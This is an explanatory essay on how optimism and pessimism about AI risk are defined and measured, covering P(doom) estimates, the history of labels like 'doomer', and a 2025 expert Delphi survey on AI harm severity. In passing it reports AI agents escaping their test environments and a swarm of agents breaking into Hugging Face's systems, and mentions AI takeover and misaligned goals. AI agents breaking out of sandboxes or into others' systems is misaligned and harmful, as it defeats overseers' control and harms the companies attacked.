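# Optimists and pessimists about AI risk: how their views are measured and why they disagree

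## Risk, severity and the two labels

Optimists and pessimists about AI risk disagree over how much harm advanced AI will do. In everyday speech, an optimist expects AI to turn out well, and a pessimist expects it to turn out badly, perhaps even to kill everyone. Researchers and internet writers argued about this for years before the public took notice in 2023, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. The argument was in the news again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. The L.A. Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), reported his claim that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

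Journalists, politicians and people in the debate often call someone an optimist or a pessimist without asking how much harm that person expects from AI. They may base the label on the person's forecast, values or temperament, or on the laws the person supports. Together, these make up a person's stance on AI risk, and guessing one part from another causes much confusion.

### Likelihood and severity

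Likelihood is the probability that a stated harm happens within a stated period. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. The two are easy to confuse because the word "risk" covers both.

A 10% chance of losing 100 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1,000 dollars have the same expected loss of 10 dollars (0.10 × 100 and 0.01 × 1,000), yet many people would much rather face one than the other. Suppose a woman owns 1,100 dollars, and every halving of her money hurts her equally, whether she drops from 1,000 to 500 or from 100 to 50. Economists call this logarithmic utility. She would pay about 10.40 dollars to avoid the 10% gamble and about 26 dollars to avoid the 1% gamble, because the rarer loss would leave her with only 100 dollars. Her neighbour agrees with her about the odds but worries only about the 100-dollar loss, because he treats a 1% chance as something that won't happen.

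With more than two possible outcomes, the same multiplication gives an expected severity, which is the average of the severity levels on a scale, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who assigns a 90% probability to a harm of 0, 9% to a harm of 10 and 1% to a harm of 100 has an expected severity of 1.9, more than half of which comes from the outcome she thinks least likely.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) applied this kind of reasoning to AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They imagined a benevolent planner who decides for humanity how much risk of extinction to accept in exchange for faster growth. With a degree of risk aversion they consider realistic, the planner spends a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and may give up the technology altogether if some risk of extinction cannot be eliminated. The result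 can reverse if the benefit of extra wealth grows without limit, because the riches of the good outcome can then outweigh extinction when the outcomes are averaged. Even then, the planner spends heavily on safety.

How much extra wealth is worth depends on a person's values, and no discovery about AI would settle it. So two people could agree exactly on the probability of extinction and still disagree about whether to keep building AI.

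### Existential catastrophe

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI harms by severity. The least severe are harms to particular people or places, such as a self-driving car crash or a biased hiring system. They call a risk catastrophic if it would affect roughly 10% or more of the world's population but leave room for recovery. One of their historical examples is the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe's population. Existential risks are those from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

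An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Growiec and Prettner adopt the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 wording, which defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Both definitions depend mainly on whether humanity can recover, and less on how many people die. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild, but a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would, even if nobody died. A person can therefore expect enormous harm from AI and still think an existential catastrophe very unlikely.

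### P(doom) and the spread of estimates

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment, and it reached the newspapers in 2023. People often give the number without saying what counts as doom or by when. Growiec and Prettner say it typically means the probability of human extinction within the 21st century, and they use a separate symbol for the probability of extinction once transformative AI has arrived. Others define doom more broadly. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who later headed research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave two figures that could each be called his P(doom): about 50% that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about 20% that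 AI takes over.

The estimates of public figures run from nearly zero to nearly one:

| Who | Estimate | What it covers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | below 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity | April 2024 |
| Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, AI researchers | 1% | human extinction due to AI | late 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | a catastrophic outcome, no date | July 2023 |
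| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things going "really, really badly" | September 2025 |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment researcher at Anthropic | more than 10% | human extinction within ten years | September 2026 |
| Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | more than 50% | humanity gone within ten years | October 2026 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist at Louisville | 99.9% | AI wiping out humanity within 100 years | June 2024 |

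LeCun and Yampolskiy still hold the two extreme positions. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, but he gave no new number. In the interview itself, the headline's "zero concerns" refers to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. Yampolskiy's figure comes from Lex Fridman's podcast, as Tangermann reported in *Researcher Estimates 99.9 Percent Chance AI Will Destroy Humankind*. *Roman Yampolskiy Loses It With AI Expert*, a debate with the former US science envoy for AI Rumman Chowdhury that circulated in late 2026, repeats the same 99.9% within a century in its introduction. This is weaker evidence than a new statement from Yampolskiy would be, because the introduction is in the programme's words.

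Some of the spread in the table arises because the estimates cover different periods. If the danger stayed the same from decade to decade, Yampolskiy's 99.9% over a century would be about 50% per decade, because ten halvings leave roughly one chance in a thousand of survival. The 50% figure is close to what Soares told Business Today in *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. On the same assumption, Hubinger's 10% per decade would be about 65% over a century. These conversions are only rough, because most people in the debate link the danger to the arrival of superhuman AI and so don't expect it to be constant. Still, Hubinger and Yampolskiy may be less far apart than 10% and 99.9% suggest.

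The individual figures are also less firm than they look in a table. Bengio combined a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level abilities within a decade with a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, so his 20% must be a looser judgement. At one event in June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, gave both more than 50% as his own impression and 10–20% with everything considered.

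Public figures are also a poor sample, because people who give striking estimates attract more interviews. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median probability given to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control within 100 years was 5%. The mean was 14.4%, because a minority gave high answers. Tangermann notes that 68.3% of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and expects a good future overall could look like an optimist or a pessimist, depending on which answer a reporter quotes.

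### How the names entered the debate

"Doomer" spread as an internet nickname, and it sounds like "boomer", which people already used as a put-down. The people it described seldom called themselves that. Some people reserved the word for those with a P(doom) above 80%, while others applied it to anyone who thought AI was worth worrying about.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described the quarrel that followed as an emerging conflict of identities between people most concerned about AI's existing social harms and people most concerned about possible future dangers from powerful systems. Both groups were worried about AI, so the split was not between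 optimists and pessimists. Someone in the first group might think extinction very unlikely and still want strict regulation.

The word "optimist" entered the debate in October 2023, when the investor Marc Andreessen published his Techno-Optimist Manifesto on the website of his firm, a16z. It is a statement of values about growth and technology, and it calls on readers "to be Techno-Optimists". A few weeks later Pope and Belrose launched a website called "AI Optimists" with an essay, "AI is easy to control", in which they put the risk of extinction at 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering". Belrose explained that the name stood for a belief that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is easy, along with a couple of ethical and political values. Optimism has several other meanings, and some readers took the name in one of those senses.

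The physicist and AI researcher Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replied that he was much more pessimistic. Even if the technical problem had an easy solution, he thought a catastrophic AI takeover was likely, because some people would still build power-seeking systems for profit, to win a war or just to see what happened. He also pointed out that the essay's arguments hold only if developers train future AI much as they train today's language models. Although he disagreed with the essay about what was likely to happen, Byrnes praised it for offering arguments at a time when personal attacks were becoming common on both sides.

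The brand name was less popular. In the discussion under *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, one commenter asked Belrose not to create tribes where none had existed. Another also disliked the name, but replied that the rationalist and effective altruist communities, where much of the worry about AI had developed, really were pessimistic, and that the optimists were reacting to this.

Newer names mostly describe what people want done. In *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, the Cosmos Institute contrasts people who fear for humanity's survival with people who want faster technological progress, and recommends a third way. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quoted Zak Kukoff as saying that the current US administration might be the last to include both "safetyists and accelerationists". These names are useful in a dispute over legislation, but they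 don't show how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is. Someone could favour faster development because they fear that a less careful country will get there first.

Some people have adopted the word "doomer", which others meant as an insult. One writer who went from excitement about AI to extreme concern used it in his title, *The Education of a Doomer* (2026). Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky reject both labels. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, on their book's website, they describe themselves as realists by temperament and ask readers to judge the arguments instead.

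### Three questions

People's labels don't always match their estimates of severity. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, calls himself a techno-optimist in the short term, though his P(doom) is 50%. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses extinction by 2030 as a fantasy but also says that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks. Amodei wrote a long, hopeful essay in 2024, partly because people took him for a doomer, and gave his 25% estimate the next year. Finding out how often labels and estimates differ would require data beyond these few cases.

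A researcher could measure different parts of a person's stance by asking for a probability, asking how bad things might get, or looking at conduct. Soares says he has put nothing into his retirement account for about a decade, which fits his forecast. But he stopped contributing long before he gave the figure of 50%, so this is weak evidence of how high his estimate is today.

Finally, living with the technology may change what people think of it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who found the case for extinction intellectually convincing in 2022, though it didn't feel real, and who later found more moderate accounts of the danger more persuasive. Until the break-in, this writer doubted deep down that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible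 within the next few years. The incident did not change LeCun's view. He told Forlini that the agents had done what people asked of them, inside badly designed test environments. Finding out which reaction is more common would require asking many people the same questions before and after such events.

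## Deciding what "optimist" and "pessimist" mean

A researcher who wants to know whether an event like the Hugging Face break-in turns optimists into pessimists must first decide who was an optimist before it. People in the AI debate use the word in at least six senses. An optimist may be someone who thinks serious harm is unlikely, who thinks the likely outcome is good, who has a hopeful temperament, who trusts a plan for reducing the risk, who thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, or who opposes regulation or a pause. "Pessimist" has the opposite meanings. The same person can easily be an optimist in one sense and a pessimist in another.

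### Probability and value

An online dictionary's guide, *“Optimistic” vs. “Pessimistic”*, describes an optimistic person as one who expects good things to happen. This everyday meaning combines two judgements, that something is likely and that it is good.

According to the philosopher Massin in *Defining Optimisms*, a person is optimistic that something will happen if she believes that it is probable enough and that it would be good enough. He calls this factual optimism, because the facts can prove either belief wrong.

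One of his examples is Sarah, who wants humanity to die out by 2050 because she thinks people endanger the ecosphere, but who doesn't expect it to happen. Even if extinction were coming, she wouldn't be an optimist unless she believed it was. The definition depends on the person's own values, so someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity and looks forward to it is an optimist. This case is not purely imaginary, since Yoshua Bengio has complained of people who seem to want humans to welcome their "future overlords".

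The word "enough" in Massin's definition is there to handle cases like that of a man with cancer who gives himself a 70% chance of surviving the next month. He thinks survival would be good and is more likely than not, yet it would be odd to call him optimistic about it. The definition doesn't specify how probable is enough. In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of doom at about 33%, in an essay on why he was less of a doomer than some people. He gave humanity slightly worse odds than the cancer patient gave himself, although over a much longer period. Alexander was comparing himself with people whose estimates of doom were higher than his.

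Someone can also be optimistic about part of a problem and pessimistic about the whole. In another of Massin's examples, a woman thinks technology could solve climate change but expects the climate to keep warming, because people are becoming more hostile to technology. Byrnes similarly argued that an AI takeover was likely even if the technical problem had an easy solution.

Some writers use both words to describe errors in judgment. They call people optimists only if their estimates are rosier than the evidence justifies, so someone who gives a 99% chance of a good outcome isn't automatically an optimist. This is a reasonable way to criticise a forecast, but researchers can't use it to sort people in a survey, because they would need to know the right probability first.

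### Temperament and plans

A commenter on Nate Soares's *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, posted on LessWrong on 2 December 2023, distinguished an epistemic and a dispositional sense of each word. In the epistemic sense, an optimist thinks doom is unlikely and a pessimist thinks it is likely. In the dispositional sense, an optimist is hopeful and a pessimist is despondent and fatalistic.

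The commenter accepted that hopefulness and a low estimate of doom go together to some extent, because expecting everyone to die is bad for a person's mood, and depression can distort judgement. But hopefulness is generally a good trait, and people who use one word for both may start to treat a low estimate of doom as a good trait too, instead of checking whether it is correct. "Optimist" also sounds morally better than "pessimist", so tension is inevitable when one side calls itself that.

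Another comment in the discussion separates probability, utility and "steam". Utility is how good or bad the outcome would be, and steam is roughly the drive that comes from having a plan one expects to keep believing in. Someone could put the probability of extinction below 1% and still be a pessimist, because it would be so terrible and she can think of nothing to do about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, might be optimistic even though it regards extinction as likely and terrible, because it has steam for preventing it.

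The alignment researcher John Wentworth described a plan of this kind in December 2021. He wanted to clear up some basic confusions about what an agent is, then build an AI that learns human values, and do both before AI killed everyone. He gave the plan a better than 50% chance of working in time. One participant in the LessWrong discussion called another researcher, known as davidad, an optimist about the world, but admitted not knowing what probability davidad gave to an AI takeover.

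Determination also differs from confidence. A 2020 essay on progress distinguishes descriptive optimism, the expectation that things will go well, from prescriptive optimism, the decision to work for a good outcome whatever the odds. The French novelist Romain Rolland had earlier combined prescriptive optimism with descriptive pessimism in a phrase that the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci later took up, usually shortened to "pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will". Wentworth's 50% was a forecast about his plan that events could prove wrong, unlike a resolution to keep trying.

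The Wikiversity chapter *Optimism and pessimism* (2021) names the Life Orientation Test, which Michael Scheier and Charles Carver developed in 1985, as psychologists' main method of measuring temperament. A researcher could give people this test alongside a question about AI and see how strongly the results correlate. Neither could replace the other, because a person's temperament can differ from their view of a particular outcome. In one of Massin's examples, Julie is gloomy by nature but optimistic about the cake she has just put in the oven, while Paul is cheerful by nature but pessimistic about the cake because he saw her forget the yeast.

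Massin also describes focal optimism, the habit of attending to the good side of things. Two people may agree on how much wine is in a half-full glass and on how good wine is, but one thinks about the wine and the other about the empty part. Two AI researchers who both put the probability of extinction from AI at 10% could differ in the same way, with one giving talks about the cures AI might find and the other about the risk of extinction. A survey that collected only probabilities would not show this difference.

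Yudkowsky and Soares's claim to be neither optimists nor pessimists is about temperament. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they add that they are much more optimistic than the average person about the promise of nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war. They also think humanity can stop the development of superintelligent AI, and that the future would then probably be wonderful. Their worry about AI therefore can't come from a general dislike of technology. Calling themselves realists is weaker evidence, because most optimists and pessimists would do the same. Soares's estimate of more than 50% within ten years makes him an epistemic pessimist about AI by almost any cut-off.

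### Benefits, risks and rules

Philosophers who write about techno-optimism are usually concerned with technology's overall effect. In 2022 John Danaher defined it as the stance that "technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad". By this definition, the good must outweigh the bad, and technology must be a large part of the reason. Danaher thinks strong forms of techno-optimism are hard to justify, and he defends a modest version that rests on human agency.

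Another philosopher replied that the definition is too strict. Suppose someone scores the world at −50, with more bad in it than good, and believes technology will raise it to −10. She expects a large improvement, but she isn't a techno-optimist on Danaher's definition, because the bad still outweighs the good. The definition fits single technologies even less well, since a person can be optimistic about gene editing without thinking it will make the good outweigh the bad in the whole world.

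The critic instead defines an optimist about a technology as someone who believes that its possible outcomes, given their probabilities, are favourable enough that people should prefer its arrival to the status quo. This refines the simpler idea that techno-optimists think technology makes things better, because most people see several possible outcomes, some good and some bad. Under the refined definition, someone who gives AI an 80% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of causing extinction is a pessimist, even though she thinks it will probably go well. The critic thinks that calling her view optimism would sound like a cynical joke.

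This version is better than Danaher's for the practical question of whether to welcome a technology. Its weakness is that "favourable" depends on how bad extinction is compared with how good the benefits are, so two people with identical probabilities can reach opposite answers, as with the benevolent planner in Growiec and Prettner's model.

It also needs probabilities, which some people refuse to give. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for choosing without them. The decision-maker picks an optimism-pessimism coefficient, α, between 0 and 1 and values each option at α × (best case) + (1 − α) × (worst case). If the best case for AI is worth 100 and the worst is worth −1,000, an α of 0.95 gives +45 and an α of 0.9 gives −10, so a small change in optimism reverses the decision.

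The rule can value bets too highly or too low. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if some event happens, another pays a dollar if it doesn't, and nobody knows the probability. Together, the tickets are certain to pay exactly one dollar. Someone with an α of 0.7 who values them one at a time would pay up to $1.40 for the pair, while someone with an α of 0.3 would pay at most $0.60.

In other uses, optimism is partly a view about who should be in charge. *The Church of Techno-Optimism* (Dusablon, 2019) quotes the historian Margaret O'Mara, who defined techno-optimism as the belief that "technology and technologists are building the future" and that everyone else, including government, "needs to catch up". Someone could believe this and still expect a good deal of harm along the way.

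Yann LeCun combined several of these meanings in a post about what he called the silent majority of AI scientists. He said that they either don't believe in extinction scenarios or believe that people can make AI safe, and that they think open-source development is the best way to do it. His majority could therefore include people who think extinction is quite possible but preventable. Bengio replied that people can make AI safe, but that the world invests 50 to 100 times more in making AI capable than in safety and governance. He compared giving everyone powerful open-source AI to letting everyone own a machine gun. News articles called LeCun the optimist and Bengio the pessimist, although both said that people could make AI safer.

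Policy views don't follow directly from risk estimates. Yudkowsky and Soares say on their book's website that even someone who puts the odds at fifty-fifty has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. A LessWrong commenter said he could be called an AI optimist because he thinks a treaty against superintelligence is quite achievable, but he would be a pessimist if optimism meant opposition to regulation.

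### Why some writers see three camps

Two labels also leave out people who worry mainly about something other than extinction. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, divides experts into three camps. "Doomers" such as Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark fear the end of the world. "Boosters" such as Marc Andreessen and LeCun fear that panic and regulation will stop AI from doing enormous good. "Realists" such as the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Timnit Gebru worry most that powerful people and institutions will use AI to harm others.

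Any two of the three camps agree on something that the third disagrees with. The last row of the table is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the mental work people do.

| Claim | Doomers | Realists | Boosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses serious risks that some people are playing down | agree | agree | disagree |
| Existential risk should not be a big worry now | disagree | agree | agree |
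| Something like AGI is possible within a few years | agree | disagree | agree |

If these answers are right, the three camps can't be ranked on a single scale of optimism. On such a scale, a question that divides the camps at one cut-off can separate the most or least optimistic camp from the other two, but it can't separate the middle camp from both its neighbours. In the table, each camp answers one question differently from the other two, including whichever camp is placed in the middle.

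At the Munk Debate on AI in 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Mitchell argued that it doesn't. LeCun spoke of AI's potential and treated the dangers as technical problems that engineers would solve. Mitchell doubted that AI could become an existential threat in the near term and was more worried about job losses and disinformation. Dividing the speakers into optimists and pessimists would have put her with LeCun despite these concerns.

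Several readers of the essay thought three camps were still too few. One pointed out that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run leading AI companies, were both publicly worried about existential risk and enthusiastic about building AI. This reader suggested separate scales for how dangerous AI is, how much to worry about powerful people using it, and how hard the danger is to prevent. Judging by public statements at the time, the reader thought Altman and Yudkowsky agreed about the danger and disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to prevent. Others objected to the name "realist" because it assumes that this camp is right.

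The essay's author replied that the camps describe positions better than people, and mentioned an interview in which Mitchell had accepted existential risk as a possibility but given it a lower priority. The three camps do seem most useful for describing positions. They explain why an argument has become confused, but assigning each person to one camp would leave out much of what that person thinks.

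### Whether to use the labels at all

In response to a post about the terms, a self-identified AI optimist argued that optimists think AI will go well, pessimists think it will go badly, and "It's not that deep." The commenter also complained that the post was biased and came close to insulting people who disagreed with it by comparing them to nationalists or extremists. The post's author replied that almost everyone accepts that AI could go well, so the useful questions are how likely that is and what would make it likelier. Knowing that someone is an optimist doesn't show whether they support open-source AI or a pause.

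The commenter has a point about public figures at the extremes. Readers can tell without a technical definition that LeCun expects less harm than Roman Yampolskiy. The ordinary meanings of "optimist" and "pessimist" work much less well for someone like Alexander, whose estimate is 33%, and many survey respondents will also fall somewhere in the middle.

Others have proposed different terms. One LessWrong post recommends plain descriptions, such as "people who assign 80+% to Doom", partly because a longer phrase discourages writers from discussing people instead of arguments. If a short name is necessary, the post suggests "AI pessimist" for someone who thinks a bad outcome is quite likely and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks only that the danger is big enough to worry about. Nevin Freeman suggested replacing "doomer" with "AI prepper". Rob Bensinger proposed separate terms for people's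 views on whether and when to build AGI, because "doomer" tends to mix people's policy views with how likely they think doom is.

One critic of these efforts preferred to keep using "doomer" until the people it describes agree on another word, because it was the most descriptive term despite its problems. The critic would rather be rude than inaccurate. But "doomer" isn't especially accurate, because people disagree about how high a P(doom) it requires.

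### Four people and six definitions

Who counts as an optimist or a pessimist depends heavily on the definition, as four invented people show. Each gives a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 if current policies continue, and scores the possible outcomes on a scale where a world without advanced AI is worth 0.

Ruth, a nurse, thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing human extinction. She scores extinction at −1,000 and the alternative, a slightly more comfortable life, at +10. Karl, an investor, puts the chance of extinction at 30%. He scores extinction at −100 and the wonderful future he otherwise expects at +100. Both are cheerful and would support a pause in AI development, though neither knows of a plan that would change the odds much.

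Leila, a diplomat, is gloomy. She thinks there is a 40% chance of extinction, which she scores at −1,000, and she scores a good outcome at +100. She supports a pause and is confident that she can negotiate a treaty that would cut the risk to 5%. Owen, a philosopher, is also gloomy. He thinks there is a 90% chance that AI replaces humanity. He scores that outcome at +50, because he believes the machines would be better than people, and the alternative at 0. He opposes a pause and does not want to reduce the risk.

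| Who counts as an optimist | Ruth | Karl | Leila | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts extinction below 10% | yes (2%) | no (30%) | no (40%) | no (90%) |
| Gives at least 80% to an outcome they consider good | yes (98%) | no (70%) | no (60%) | yes (90%) |
| Has a hopeful temperament | yes | yes | no | no |
| Trusts a plan to reduce the risk | no | no | yes | no |
| Thinks the benefits outweigh the risks on average | no (−10.2) | yes (+40) | no (−340) | yes (+45) |
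| Opposes a pause | no | no | no | yes |

The averages in the fifth row are calculated like expected severity, but they count benefits as well as harms. For Ruth, the average is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2, so she would rather do without advanced AI, even though she thinks it will almost certainly do no great harm. Karl seriously holds the view that the philosopher took for a cynical joke.

No two rows divide the four people in the same way. Counting how many rows make each person an optimist doesn't help either, because Ruth and Owen would each get three out of six, although she puts the chance of extinction at 2% and he puts it at 90%.

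### What a usable definition must state

A definition based on probability is the easiest to check, but it has to name the outcome. Pope and Belrose's figure of 1% is for human extinction, and Belrose later explained that it excludes disasters caused by misuse. Byrnes was worried partly about people deliberately building dangerous systems, so some of the gap between his view and theirs may be because they were counting different things.

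The definition also needs to specify a time period. If Karl thinks most of the danger lies in the second half of the century, he might put the probability of extinction by 2035 at only 3%. He would count as an optimist in a survey about extinction by 2035 but not in one about extinction by 2100.

The assumed policy matters just as much. In December 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. Three years later Paul Christiano put the total risk at 10–20%, and said that an irreversible catastrophe was reasonably likely if nobody worked on alignment. His 10–20% accounts for the effect of such work, while Shah's remaining 10% assumes no additional intervention, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Leila's answers change even more. If she assumes that her treaty is in force, her estimate falls to 5% and her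 average rises from −340 to +45. She then counts as an optimist in the first, second and fifth rows of the table, although her views haven't changed.

Finally, the researcher has to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 1%, none of the four is an optimist about extinction, and with a cut-off of 35%, Ruth and Karl both are. No fact about AI makes 10% the right choice. A researcher should therefore fix the cut-off before seeing the answers, and publish the probabilities along with the labels so that readers can apply a different cut-off.

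A usable definition might therefore call someone an optimist if they think AI has less than a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, through accident or misuse, assuming current policies continue. Temperament, plans, values and policy views would each need a separate question.

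## Choosing a scale of harm

Under a definition based only on extinction, someone who thinks extinction very unlikely counts as an optimist, even if they expect AI to help terrorists start a pandemic that kills two million people. Measuring such a view requires a scale that also covers lesser harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), one of the most detailed attempts so far, asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm they expected from 24 risks. It used a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which anonymous experts see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own.

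### Five levels and two scenarios

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the researchers showed the panelists how everyone had answered, along with the written comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. The results came out in June 2026.

The 24 risks come from a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They include toxic content, loss of privacy, unemployment, AI-assisted weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Panelists rated only the risks they said they knew about. 163 people claimed expertise in AI systems' lack of transparency, but only 34 in environmental harm.

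For each risk, a panelist divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the project with the University of Queensland, has published the whole scale. It covers ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | none, or minor injuries | under $10,000 | none, or minor violations |
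| 2. Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | global democratic collapse, or authoritarian rule that nobody can end |

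The other seven are toxic content, discrimination, violations of civil rights, loss of privacy, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, panelists had to use the one that reached the highest level.

Each panelist answered for two scenarios. In "Business as Usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. In "Pragmatic Mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would steer the answers. As a result, panelists may have imagined quite different policies. One objected to "cost-effective", arguing that people who run nuclear plants don't economise on safety.

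The five-year period was also a compromise. Saeri and colleagues thought that three years would tie the answers too closely to what AI could already do, and that ten or fifteen would add a great deal of uncertainty. But many people who worry about extinction expect the worst danger to come after 2030, and they had no way to report that in this survey.

### Calculating expected severity

The researchers give each risk a single score, its expected severity:

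expected severity = (1 × p₁) + (2 × p₂) + (3 × p₃) + (4 × p₄) + (5 × p₅)

Here p₁ is the probability of negligible harm, p₂ that of minor harm, and so on. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic. The sum is 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.25 = 2.55.

This score doesn't show how the probability is spread across levels of harm. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm, which might mean a few dozen deaths, scores 3.0. So does a risk with an even chance of negligible harm, which might kill nobody, and catastrophic harm, which might kill more than a million people. One panelist, commenting on AI systems with goals of their own, expected many narrow systems, each causing some economic and social damage. The panelist therefore put less probability on the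 extremes than someone who expects a single superintelligence that either shares human goals or destroys everything. These two people could give the risk the same score despite expecting very different outcomes.

MIT FutureTech also reports the probability of substantial harm or worse, which is 50% in its example. This measure distinguishes the two risks that score 3.0, but it makes the certain one look worse, with a probability of 100% rather than 50%. Researchers concerned with catastrophe need to report the probability of the top level of harm separately.

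The score also treats the steps between levels as equal, but the minimum financial loss at each of the upper levels is at least a hundred times that of the level below. Replacing the level numbers in the 2.55 example with these minimum losses, and counting negligible harm as zero, gives an expected loss of about $5 billion. The 5% chance of catastrophe accounts for 99.7% of that loss, but only 0.25 of the original 2.55 score, or about a tenth.

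So a score from 1 to 5 is roughly an average of how many digits the loss has. That suits someone like the woman with logarithmic utility in the first section, who thinks each hundredfold increase in harm is about as bad as the one before, but not someone who thinks a million deaths are a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths.

### What the panel expected

These are the five risks with the highest expected severity under Business as Usual. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misaligned goals or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems.

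| Risk | Expected severity | Catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval | Catastrophic harm with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

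The scores are almost identical, but the probabilities of catastrophe run from 12.8% to 21.5%. Misaligned AI, the risk that worries many people with a high P(doom), isn't among the five. The panel gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophic harm, well above the figure for false information, but its average severity over all five levels was lower. Someone who read only the ranking by expected severity would think the panel worried more about false information than about misaligned AI.

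Under Business as Usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, expected severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. None fell below 5%. The biggest falls were in risks that started high, perhaps because the panel thought they were easier to reduce, or because they had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say they can't tell which from their study design.

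The count of 18 is uncertain. The interval for false information goes down to 8.9%, so a slightly different panel might have put that risk below 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level and say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across that level.

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability that at least one of the 18 risks would lead to catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, that probability would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so one event could count twice. If the risks overlapped as much as possible, the combined probability could be as low as 21.5%, the highest of the individual figures.

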